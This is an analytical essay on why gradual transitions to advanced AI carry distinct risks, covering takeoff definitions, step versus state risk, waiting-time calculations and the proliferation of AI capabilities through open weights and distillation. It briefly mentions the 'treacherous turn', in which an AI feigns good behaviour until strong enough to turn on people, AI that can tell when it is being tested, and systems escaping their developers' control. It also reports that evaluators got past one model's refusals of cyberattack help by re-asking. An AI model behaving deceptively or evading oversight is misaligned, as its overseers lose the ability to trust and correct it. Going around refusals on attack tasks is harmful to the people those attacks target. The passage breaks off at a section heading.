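# Arguments that gradual AI transitions carry their own distinct risks

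## What a gradual transition is and why many people want one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. Many researchers fear that the transition to a world with such systems could go catastrophically wrong, because people might lose control of the systems or use them against one another. Much of the advice on avoiding this is to make the transition gradually. Developers who raise capability a little at a time can see what goes wrong with each system while the damage is still small, and governments get time to write rules.

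Some critics of this advice share the fear behind it but argue that a gradual transition has dangers of its own, some of which a quick one would shorten or skip. They are not necessarily recommending haste, since a slow transition can carry distinct dangers and still be the better choice. The worst dangers on both sides are existential risks, a term that *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses for both human extinction and any decline in humanity's potential from which it could not recover. The definition therefore includes losses that kill nobody, and one of the objections to gradual transitions concerns such a loss.

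### Three meanings of "gradual"

The word "gradual" covers three different things, and writers often shift between them. A transition can be slow, meaning that it takes many years. It can be continuous, meaning that each system is only a little more capable than the one before. Or it can be staged, meaning that developers stop at set points to check what they have built before going on. Anthropic announced a modest stop of this sort at the end of November 2026. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The frontier here means the most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the developers who build them.

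A transition can be slow, continuous or staged without having the other two properties. Suppose AI stays at today's level for ten years, jumps halfway to a level far beyond human ability overnight, stalls for another ten years and then jumps the rest of the way, with no inspections at any point. That transition is slow, but neither continuous nor staged. If AI instead improves steadily and reaches the same level within a year, without pausing, the transition is continuous but neither slow nor staged. If it gets there in three months through five equal jumps, with a two-week pause after each one for engineers to inspect the systems, the transition is staged but neither slow nor continuous.

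Objections to gradualism apply to some of these transitions and not others. Danger that builds up over time counts against a transition that takes twenty years, but mostly not against a continuous one that takes a year. The worry that people will give up control without noticing applies much more to the continuous one-year transition, because it has no pauses at which anyone has to decide whether to continue. That worry has less force against a staged transition, at least if the inspectors know what to look for. Rivals catching up with the leader are a problem for slow transitions in general, and for staged ones whenever the pauses bind only the leader.

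The phrase "slow takeoff" causes a good deal of confusion. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Two Oxford researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, gave an early definition in an essay on which speeds are desirable. They measured the time from the first near-human AI either to one that far exceeds people in almost all areas or to a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. A fast takeoff lasts months, weeks or days, and a slow one lasts years or decades. (The two endpoints could be far apart, since an economy may take years to absorb AI that is already more capable than its workers.) A takeoff of any speed could begin soon or much later.

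Other writers then began to use "slow" for a takeoff without jumps, however long it took. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* traces the confusion to the researcher Paul Christiano, who popularised the phrase and happened to expect a takeoff that was both smoother and later. The post's author had long taken the phrase to mean more calendar time. But a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner. If AI improves by small increments, useful but imperfect systems exist early and speed up the research that leads to the next ones, which doesn't happen if progress has to wait for a single breakthrough. The post prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp", and warns that policy makers who hear "slow" and "fast" will confuse how abrupt the takeoff is with when it happens.

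It is less clear how strongly smoothness and early arrival go together, and smoothness alone doesn't show how long a transition will take. A commenter on *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* noted that one person can coherently expect a sudden leap next week while another expects a gradual takeoff between 2150 and 2200. The claim that smoother means sooner holds "all else being equal", but the commenter doubted that this phrase has a clear meaning when two imagined futures differ in so many ways.

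### Risks of waiting and risks of moving

Whether a slow transition has a downside depends partly on the kind of risk involved. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* illustrates this with asteroids. Unless people can deflect them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have struck the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it can happen. A step risk comes from making a change, and it does not in general grow with the time the change takes.

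Surgery involves both state risk and step risk. A patient with a weak artery faces a state risk every week the artery goes untreated. The operation to repair it is a step risk. Taking four hours over it instead of two does not in itself double the danger, and the extra care may well reduce it. But having an open chest is also dangerous, so the operation creates a new state risk that accumulates the longer it lasts.

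The EA Forum entry treats AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, and adds that step risks create no presumption for or against prolonging a transition. Much of the appeal of a slow transition rests on this classification. If the danger lies in the step itself, taking longer adds little risk and gives people time to do the step well. Critics reply that the period in which AI passes from secure human control to being able to determine the future may last long enough to become a state, in which risk grows with time.

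The case for patience also depends on how safe the world is before the transition begins. Bostrom judged the state risks of life before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself, which favours waiting. *Superintelligence 27*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, includes a dissent. It argues that because astronomers see so many stars and no trace of other civilisations, something seems to stop civilisations before they spread. A runaway AI that colonised space would be as visible as the civilisation that built it, so it cannot explain their absence, and the real obstacle may be some other danger that comes before AI. One participant answered that an AI could destroy its makers without ever leaving their planet. The dissent is too speculative to carry much weight, but it is right to question whether waiting is safe.

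Economists have adopted the same distinction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) analyse state risk first and then what they call transition risk. They examine a common view among people who worry about the long term, that new technology has so far raised the risk of catastrophe and faster progress could raise it further. On this view, anyone who cares about the distant future should therefore want technology to develop more slowly.

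### The case for going slowly

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument is more specific to AI. They thought people had discussed at length which takeoff speed was likely but had said much less about which was better. They gave three reasons to prefer a slow takeoff.

The first reason is that safety research could be better targeted. Researchers who work long before AGI do not know what form it will take, so some of their work will turn out to be useless. During a slow takeoff, they could study AGI itself, or something close to it, and tailor their work accordingly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord guessed that this might make the work several times more valuable.

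They thought the second reason, public concern, might matter more. Once the danger looks imminent, concern could spread through society until work on the problem has at least as much support as work on climate change does. The amount of safety work might then grow to perhaps hundreds of times everything done before. Some research has to happen in sequence because one result depends on another, and adding researchers cannot speed that up, but a slow takeoff also leaves more time for it.

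Both figures are rough guesses with no model behind them. Both reasons also depend on more than calendar time. Researchers can target their work better only if the systems they study resemble the dangerous ones that come later, and the public will worry only if the danger is visible early. A long wait followed by a sudden jump, like the lift that stands still for ten years and then rises fifty floors, provides neither. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had in mind a takeoff that is slow and visibly under way.

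Their third reason is that a slow takeoff spreads power. A company that develops AGI commercially would probably license copies of it for many uses, and competitors would have time to catch up. The likely result is a multipolar period, in which several actors hold advanced AI and none can impose its will on the rest. The term comes from international relations, where, according to another EA Forum entry, it strictly means more than two centres of power, though some scholars use it for any number above one. The debate about AI generally follows the looser use, so a world with two rival powers counts as multipolar.

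Cotton-Barratt and Ord saw two advantages in a spread of power. It would roughly preserve the existing balance, at least for a while, which would leave more time for safety work. It would also make the world less dependent on any single system. They mentioned the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to succeed. If one AI among many does this, the others remain. But they said it was unclear to them whether multipolar outcomes are good overall.

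Critics have turned this reason into an objection, and Bostrom had already counted it as a drawback. When *Superintelligence* considers whether computer emulations of human brains would bring a slower takeoff, the summary in *Superintelligence 27* lists possibly better control as an advantage of the slower takeoff and a higher chance of a multipolar outcome as a disadvantage. The book weighs the same two considerations when it discusses computer hardware. Plentiful hardware could make the takeoff faster, which has the advantage of making a singleton (a single power with no rival able to challenge it) more likely and the disadvantage of leaving less opportunity to respond. Bostrom therefore agreed with Cotton-Barratt and Ord that a slower takeoff makes power more likely to be spread among several actors, but they disagreed about whether that is desirable.

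Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people should push towards a slow takeoff wherever they have any influence, because the extra safety work it would allow could easily outweigh other considerations. They thought this could even be a reason to prefer AI modelled on the brain, which would be harder to understand and control than AI with a clear internal structure, but might also be worse at improving itself because of the same opacity. However, they advised safety researchers to prepare mainly for a fast takeoff, because so little work would get done in time that each extra piece would matter more.

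### From a single moment to a series of systems

OpenAI made a version of this argument company policy. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it said a gradual transition was better than a sudden one because people, policymakers and institutions would have time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and introduce regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. It wanted to release successively stronger systems and learn from each, to minimize the situations where the world gets only one try. But it also expected that a transition that started slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages. This is a problem for the policy, because extra time would be most valuable in those stages.

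Two years later, OpenAI said it no longer thought of AGI as a discontinuous moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI will arrive in a single jump, developers can only practice for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they need, as OpenAI did when it at first held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the present one, so releasing systems to the public becomes part of safety work. OpenAI recalled that people in the field saw its release of ChatGPT as a setback or as a chance to learn, depending on which view they held. It acknowledged that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive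 for later ones.

A critic soon objected to the word "continuous". In forecasting, progress is continuous when each new result follows the past trend, even if that trend is very steep. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, a signed piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that represents only its author's views, noted that the same OpenAI page predicts a future more different from today than today is from the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. The critic read this as centuries of change in a few years, and asked how that could be slow and manageable. That reading goes a little beyond the text, which gives a date for the start of the change but not for its completion. The underlying complaint is still sound, because continuity makes each system similar to the last but doesn't guarantee that people will have time to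 learn from one before the next arrives.

By late 2026, the heads of leading laboratories wanted to create that time deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on developers to improve their models more slowly, without halting. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold.

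There are four objections to preferring a gradual transition. A longer transition exposes the world to danger for longer. It also gives more actors time to acquire each dangerous capability, including some who are less careful than the leader or who intend harm. Rivals with advanced AI spend more years in which none can dominate the others, and in any of those years they may cut corners on safety or go to war. Finally, people who hand over work and decisions to AI a little at a time may lose control of their future without anyone ever choosing to give it up.

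## How a longer transition adds up risk

Waiting before a dangerous step makes sense only if the wait removes more risk than it adds, and a short calculation can compare the two. Suppose people can choose when to make the crossing, the period or moment in which AI passes from secure human control to being able to determine the future, and that each year of safety research makes it less dangerous. While they wait, the world faces a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The hazard might come from weaker AI systems in the wrong hands, a war over AI, or older dangers such as nuclear weapons.

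### The best time to stop waiting

Let s(T) be the step risk of crossing after a wait of T years, and let h be the hazard rate. The chance of surviving both the wait and the crossing is

survival = (1 − s(T)) · exp(−hT)

The part in brackets is the chance that the crossing goes well, and the exponential is the chance that no catastrophe happens before it. At a hazard rate of 2% a year, for instance, a ten-year wait leaves an 82% chance of reaching the crossing.

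Now suppose that safety research removes the same proportion of the remaining step risk every year, so that s(T) = s₀ · exp(−kT). Here s₀ is the risk of crossing today and k is the rate of safety progress. The best wait is the one that makes survival most likely. Taking the logarithm of the survival formula and setting its rate of change to zero gives

k · s / (1 − s) = h

The left side is the rate at which waiting improves the odds of a successful crossing, and the right side is the rate at which waiting eats into the chance of getting that far. Solving for s gives the level of step risk at which people should stop waiting and cross:

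s = h / (h + k)

Reaching that level takes ln(s₀/s)/k years. If the step risk is already lower than that today, no wait is worthwhile.

Suppose a crossing would carry a 20% risk today and k is 0.15 a year, so research removes about 14% of the remaining risk each year. The best length of time to wait then depends heavily on the hazard rate.

| Hazard rate | Best wait | Total risk with the best wait | Total risk after 12 years |
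|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | about 12 years | 9% | 9% |
| 2% a year | about 3.5 years | 18% | 24% |
| 5% a year | none | 20% | 47% |

At the lowest hazard rate, twelve years of research lower the step risk to about 3%, while the wait adds a risk of about 6%. Crossing at once carries a 20% risk. At a hazard rate of 2% a year, any wait longer than about eight years is riskier than that, including the twelve-year plan. At 5% a year, even the first year of waiting raises the total risk, because it lowers the step risk by less than three percentage points and brings a 5% chance of catastrophe. In this example, no wait reduces the total risk once the hazard rate exceeds 3.75% a year.

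Crossing too early can also raise the total risk. Someone who crosses after 3.5 years because they believe the hazard rate is 2%, when it is really 0.5%, runs a total risk of 13% instead of 9%. So the calculation doesn't favour haste in general, but it does show that nobody can call a wait safe without some estimate of the danger during it.

Binder set out this trade-off in 2021 as a model of AGI deployment risk. Humanity can build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) at any time. An aligned system, which pursues the aims its makers intended, makes humanity permanently safe, while a misaligned one causes human extinction. The only goal is to maximise the chance of the good outcome. According to Bostrom's summary of the result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best time to build is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background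 hazard. If step risk falls by 10% a year and the hazard rate is 0.1%, this happens when step risk has fallen to about 1%.

In Binder's model, actors who face different dangers will want to cross at different times. A government that puts its own chance of destruction in war at 1% a year, ten times the figure for humanity as a whole, would best serve its own interests by launching at a step risk of about 9%. The model also implies that if the hazard rate never falls towards zero, crossing at some point is better than never crossing, however dangerous the crossing remains, because a world that waits forever under a constant hazard is certain to meet a catastrophe.

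Both results depend on the assumption that a successful crossing ends the hazard, so h should include only risks that the crossing would remove. The yearly risk of nuclear war, for example, is a reason to hurry only if an aligned superintelligence could prevent such a war. Otherwise, people would face that risk whether they crossed early or late.

The hazard rate may also be far below 2%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's rate at roughly 0.1% a year in their simulation, to match a figure that economists often cite. At that rate, the best wait in the worked example is about 23 years and the total risk falls to about 3%. They also cite an estimate that the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, is less than 1 in 870,000 a year, which would hardly justify any hurry. The objection to a long transition therefore works only if the transition itself makes the world much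 more dangerous than normal.

### Rising hazards and divided crossings

That could happen if the hazard rises during the transition, perhaps because more actors acquire dangerous systems or because rival powers come to fear each other more. The survival formula still works if hT is replaced by the hazard added up over the whole wait. The stopping rule changes very little. At each moment, people should compare what another year of research would gain with the current hazard, ignoring danger the world has already survived.

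Suppose that in the worked example the hazard rate starts at 0.5% a year and rises by 0.3 percentage points every year. The best wait shrinks from twelve years to a little over four, with a total risk of about 15%. Anyone who measured the hazard in the first year, planned a twelve-year wait and kept to it would face a total risk of about 27%. A slow transition could go wrong this way because the early years would be fairly safe, which would make waiting seem wise.

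A rising hazard doesn't always justify an early crossing, though. If the danger will soon pass, for instance because a defence against some new weapon is nearly ready, waiting can be better than crossing while the danger is high. Comparing gains and hazards at each moment is a way to identify a good time to stop waiting, but a later time may be better.

A staged transition also has several steps, each with its own risk. The chance of survival is the product of the chances of getting through each step, reduced further by the risk during the pauses. Five steps with a risk of about 4.4% each carry the same total risk as a single leap at 20%. If each step carries 2%, the total falls to just under 10%. If each is as dangerous as the single leap, the total rises to 67%.

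Dividing a transition into five equal steps reduces the total risk when each step carries clearly less than a fifth of the risk of making the transition all at once. This is plausible where risk grows faster than the size of the step. For example, safeguards built for one system may work well against a slightly better one but fail completely against a vastly better one. A reduction is less plausible where every new system brings a new chance of the same failure. If any training run might produce a misaligned system that is already capable enough to escape its developers' control, and the chance of this depends little on how far the system improves on the last, then more training runs increase the total risk.

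The pauses also have to reduce risk by more than they add. If risk grows with the square of the jump's size, five small steps might together carry a risk of only 4.4%. Adding four one-year pauses, with a hazard rate of 2% a year, brings the total to about 12%, which is still much lower than the risk of the single leap. Two-year pauses bring it to 18.5%, which removes most of the benefit.

Multiplying the risks together works only if each figure is the risk of a step given that the earlier steps went well. Suppose every step relies on the same method of keeping AI under control, and there is a 20% chance that the method is fundamentally flawed. If the flaw would cause a failure at the first step, getting through that step is evidence that the later ones are safe, and the total risk stays at 20% however many steps there are. If the flaw only matters once systems are strong enough, early successes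 are much weaker evidence.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Binder's model counts only catastrophes for humanity as a whole. Bostrom also counts the ordinary deaths that occur during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might be able to cure disease and reverse ageing. Bostrom, too, compares the choice to risky surgery, where declining the operation is also risky.

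Bostrom counts the years of life of people who already exist and excludes the long-run future, including the generations who would never be born if humanity died out. On this measure, the harm from an AI that kills everyone is limited to the years of life that about eight billion people would lose. Bostrom presents this as one way of looking at the question and leaves the view that counts future generations for later work.

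In the simplest version of the calculation, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The 1,400-year figure assumes that people keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely. Under these assumptions, an immediate launch lengthens expected life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

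Bostrom then lets safety improve with time, as in Binder's model. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ for the much lower rate after a successful one. In the version without any discounting of later years, the best time to launch is when the step risk has fallen to

s = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

This is Binder's answer with the death rate in place of the extinction rate, except that people still die at the lower rate after a success, so only the difference between the two rates counts against waiting. The resulting waits are less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, since very fast progress soon removes most of the risk and very slow progress makes waiting nearly useless.

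The best wait depends more on what is counted than on any refinement of the model. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. In the worked example above, that rate gives a best wait of about two and a half years. Counting only human extinction, at 0.1% a year, gave 23 years. Someone who cares about future generations can accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and still favour a wait nine times as long. Many people alive today do care about them, or at least want humanity to continue, and expected years of life do not capture that wish. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but thinks it may roughly cancel out, because some old people would wait for their grandchildren's sake while some young people would hurry for their grandparents'.

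The model's constant death rate also exaggerates the harm of a short delay, even on Bostrom's own measure. The actual rate, 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.8% of humanity a year. This is around a third of the rate in the model, because most people are not yet old. With the actual rate, the best wait in the worked example would be somewhere under ten years instead of two and a half, but that is still far shorter than the wait that is best for the long-run future.

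A more elaborate version concerns when a pause should happen. Bostrom divides the future into a first phase, which lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and a second phase, a deliberate pause before deploying it widely. Like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, Bostrom expects safety research to go better once researchers can study AGI itself, and adds that they could also use it to speed up their work. He therefore expects safety to improve very quickly for the first few weeks or months of the pause and fairly quickly for about another year. After that, the easier problems would run out, and progress would return to its earlier rate for several years before becoming very slow.

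If safety progress follows this pattern, the best pause often lasts a few months or a few years. It can even be worth hurrying through the first phase to reach the period when research is most productive. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The case for hurrying depends on the model's assumption that there will be a burst of progress. If the final system is much harder to study than its predecessors, perhaps because it can tell when researchers are testing it, the best time for careful work may come earlier.

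The pause in this model falls at what could be an unusually dangerous time. Bostrom argues that if death rates change sharply when AGI is close, they are more likely to rise than to fall. Systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make new biological weapons, run huge swarms of autonomous drones, disrupt politics, or raise the stakes between great powers enough to start a war. They could also help discover new medicines, but the harms could arrive sooner, because medicines have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people, which takes years.

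A higher death rate means that more people die in each month of the pause, so the best pause is shorter. In the model, doubling the death rate from 2.5% to 5% a year has a fairly small effect, because much of the safety progress comes at the start of the pause, but a larger increase would shorten the pause further. A medical breakthrough would lengthen it. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%, it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years, since most people alive today could still expect to see the launch.

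The argument about medicine is persuasive over a year or two, but less so over a transition that takes decades. The argument about harm is a list of possibilities without probabilities. Doubling a death rate of 2.5% a year would add about 200 million deaths a year in a world of eight billion people, a far worse disaster than most misuse of AI would cause. But for anyone who counts only extinction, the normal hazard rate is so low that a much smaller absolute increase would shorten the best wait considerably. In the worked example, raising the rate from 0.1% to 2% a year cuts that wait from 23 years to three and a half.

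For simplicity, Bostrom also treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event, though he acknowledges that it may be a long series of advances and deployments. He expects the main considerations to carry over. But in a gradual transition, some benefits would come early. If developers can safely release systems that speed up medical research while holding back more dangerous ones, the daily death toll is a weaker reason to hurry with the rest.

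### Does slower growth prolong the danger?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a related argument about technology as a whole. In their basic model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Some levels are safer than others, and a level might be dangerous because people can engineer viruses but cannot yet make vaccines quickly. Total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, so moving through the dangerous levels twice as fast halves the risk they contribute. Stopping at any level with a positive hazard makes catastrophe certain in the long run. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

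Speed helps in this model only if the hazard eventually falls far enough, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect it to fall. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less relative to their lives, so they will give up more for safety. Risk could rise at first and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries that grew rich. Faster growth would make the safer period come sooner.

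In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-term survival only modestly, by about 0.7 percentage points from roughly 65%. The benefit of speed also depends on technology and safety moving together. They give an example in which safety policy improves on a schedule independent of technology, and faster technological progress can then turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. AI safety research might well follow such a schedule if it needs years of human thought that more powerful AI does little to shorten.

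The main reply to their argument is that danger may come from each new invention rather than from the time between inventions. Bostrom compared technological progress to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball destroys civilisation. A reader quoted in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an early draft by Aschenbrenner, pointed out that on this picture faster growth means drawing the balls sooner, without changing the chance of drawing a black one. Slowing down then would not make us less safe, and stopping altogether would remove the risk.

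Trammell and Aschenbrenner now include this possibility in their model by letting the hazard rate vary with the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is zero, speed doesn't affect the hazard rate, so taking twice as long over the same advances doubles the accumulated risk. If the power is one, as in the urn, taking twice as long halves the yearly hazard, and the total doesn't change. If the power is two, taking twice as long halves the total. In that case, running several dangerous experiments at once is worse than running them one after another, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from the first before starting the second.

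Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that good policy could make faster progress the safer option. Some precautions, such as checking wastewater for new diseases, protect against the dangers of many experiments at once, so when progress is faster, the same precaution guards against more danger and is worth spending more on. The benefit shrinks if governments weigh safety badly against consumption, and a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse it. Even with the best policy, they say, the effect of speed on this kind of risk remains ambiguous.

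The latest version of the paper states its conclusion more cautiously than some of its admirers do. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentator's essay on the paper, concludes that when danger exists, slowing progress usually makes disaster more likely. Yet the essay also reproduces a passage saying that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiment. In that case there is a safest speed, which is above zero as long as the world already contains some danger but can be lower than the present speed. In the latest version's abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they expect this safest speed to be positive in most cases and possibly high.

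This argument concerns progress in general, so it doesn't settle how fast AI should develop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of dangerous viruses may do more for safety than speeding up or slowing down all research. Similarly, a society could slow the most capable AI while defences against pandemics and cyberattacks continue to improve, and the hazard rate might fall in the meantime. A slowdown limited to new AI systems would also affect some dangers more than others. If developers stopped training more capable systems tomorrow, the chance of a new one escaping their control would drop at once, but the chance of somebody using an existing system to build a weapon would not, and it could keep growing as more people gained access to such systems.

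## How time lets more actors acquire dangerous AI

When a developer first trains an AI system that can, for example, break into well-defended computer networks, hardly anyone else can build one. A few years later many organisations can, even if the original developer has kept its own system secure. Proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, is one of the more likely reasons the hazard rate could rise during a long transition.

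### How a capability spreads

Training an AI system takes a great deal of computing power, but the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. Chips perform more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer calculations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) collects estimates of both trends. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, new image-recognition algorithms halved the computing power required for a given accuracy every nine months. An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021.

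A capability that followed both trends would become about 3.6 times cheaper to reproduce each year. At that rate, a cost of $100 million, roughly what OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4, would fall to $1 million in less than four years. Language models may not follow the image-recognition trend exactly, but one early example comes close. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

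Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more actors can afford a system of a given standard. The performance effect is that each actor gets a better system for the same money. They imagine a large company, a smaller firm and an individual, each with a fixed budget. The large company is the first to train a system with some new capability. Later the firm can do it too, and eventually so can the individual, but by then the large company has a much stronger system.

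The leader's advantage can shrink, though. Once a system does its job almost perfectly, as programs that read handwritten digits have done for twenty years, further improvement is worth little and everyone else catches up. A pause has much the same effect, because the leader's systems stop improving while the cost of matching them keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues expect this to undermine a long pause by the leading developers. Such a pause would probably work only while few actors had the dangerous capability, and the longer it lasted, the more outsiders could train the systems those developers had agreed not to build.

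The largest developers also may not be the first to reach every dangerous capability. AlphaFold, a specialised program that predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon, and a government that watched only the biggest training runs would get no warning.

Actors can also avoid most of the cost of training. They can use published methods, although leading developers now publish much less than they did. They can steal a finished system. If a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download a copy, and nobody can recall it. Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs, such as its answers to millions of questions.

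### Why the number of holders matters

Suppose that each holder of a dangerous system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n holders does so is

risk = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is about 3% a year with three holders and about 26% with thirty. Over ten years, it rises to 26% and 95%, respectively.

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the result depends just as much on the assumption of independence. Thirty holders who have downloaded the same model may all rely on the same faulty safeguard. Defences also matter, since a holder who tries to cause a catastrophe may fail.

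| Assumption | Yearly risk, 3 holders | Yearly risk, 30 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Independent 1% chance each | 3% | 26% |
| Half of each holder's 1% comes from a flaw they all share | 2% | 14% |
| All of it comes from a shared flaw | 1% | 1% |
| Independent, but defences prevent nine catastrophes in ten | 0.3% | 3% |

Shared flaws are a plausible source of accidents, because copies of one model are likely to fail in similar ways. They are much less relevant to deliberate attacks, because two terrorist groups that run the same software still decide separately whether to use it. In the last row, a tenfold improvement in defence offsets a tenfold increase in holders, so thirty holders are as dangerous as three without the improvement.

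Holders will also differ in how dangerous they are. The first few may be large companies under public scrutiny, while later ones could include criminals who could never have afforded the original system. If 29 holders each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and a 30th has a 10% chance, the combined yearly risk is nearly 13%, mostly from the 30th. A large group could therefore be dangerous even if its average member is very safe.

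Having more developers can make a disastrous release more likely even if they all mean well. Suppose releasing a certain system would be disastrous, and each developer able to release it has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. With one developer, the chance of a release is 5%. With thirty who judge independently, it is 79%, because one mistake is enough. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Developers can reduce the problem by sharing evidence and agreeing to hold back unless most of them think a release is safe, but this is harder to arrange when there are more of them.

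### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a good measure of how quickly capabilities spread. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well open-weight models can attack computer systems. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

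AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched the best closed models of four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack, it got as far as a closed model that was nearly seven months older. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was far cheaper than a closed model with comparable results. On tasks that both could solve every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and the closed model cost $12.50. V4-Pro sometimes refused to help with an attack, but AISI got round this by asking again.

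Other estimates are similar. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the AI research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber abilities. For general capabilities, Epoch AI found that the delay averaged four months from January to May 2026, compared with about three months in its estimate from the previous October. But some of these tests may understate the gap, since developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on those with private questions. All these figures also cover only released models, so they leave out any stronger systems that the leading companies have not released.

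The gap doesn't seem to be closing steadily. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well behind the latest frontier models. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on one simulated network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

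For proliferation, however, what a follower can do matters more than how far it trails. The two institutes judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once given initial access. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that a newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. The existence of a better model elsewhere makes little difference to a criminal with such a tool, unless somebody is using the better model for defence.

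Distillation may partly explain how followers keep up. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies estimated that the companies had since 2024 extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the agencies called the practice the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. Lawfare reported that Anthropic had already complained in February that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

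China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation, calling distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). But even if distillation is common, it could still account for much of a follower's progress.

Nobody has shown publicly how far behind the Chinese companies would be without distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that the disclosures do not measure its role in China's wider AI sector. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train domestic rivals, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This is evidence that Chinese developers are refining the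 technique, but it doesn't show how much of their progress comes from it. The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's poor results on cyber tasks fit the accusations. American companies' safeguards could explain those results if they kept the most dangerous answers out of the copied material, but so could putting little effort into cyber training.

### Does a slow transition let followers catch up?

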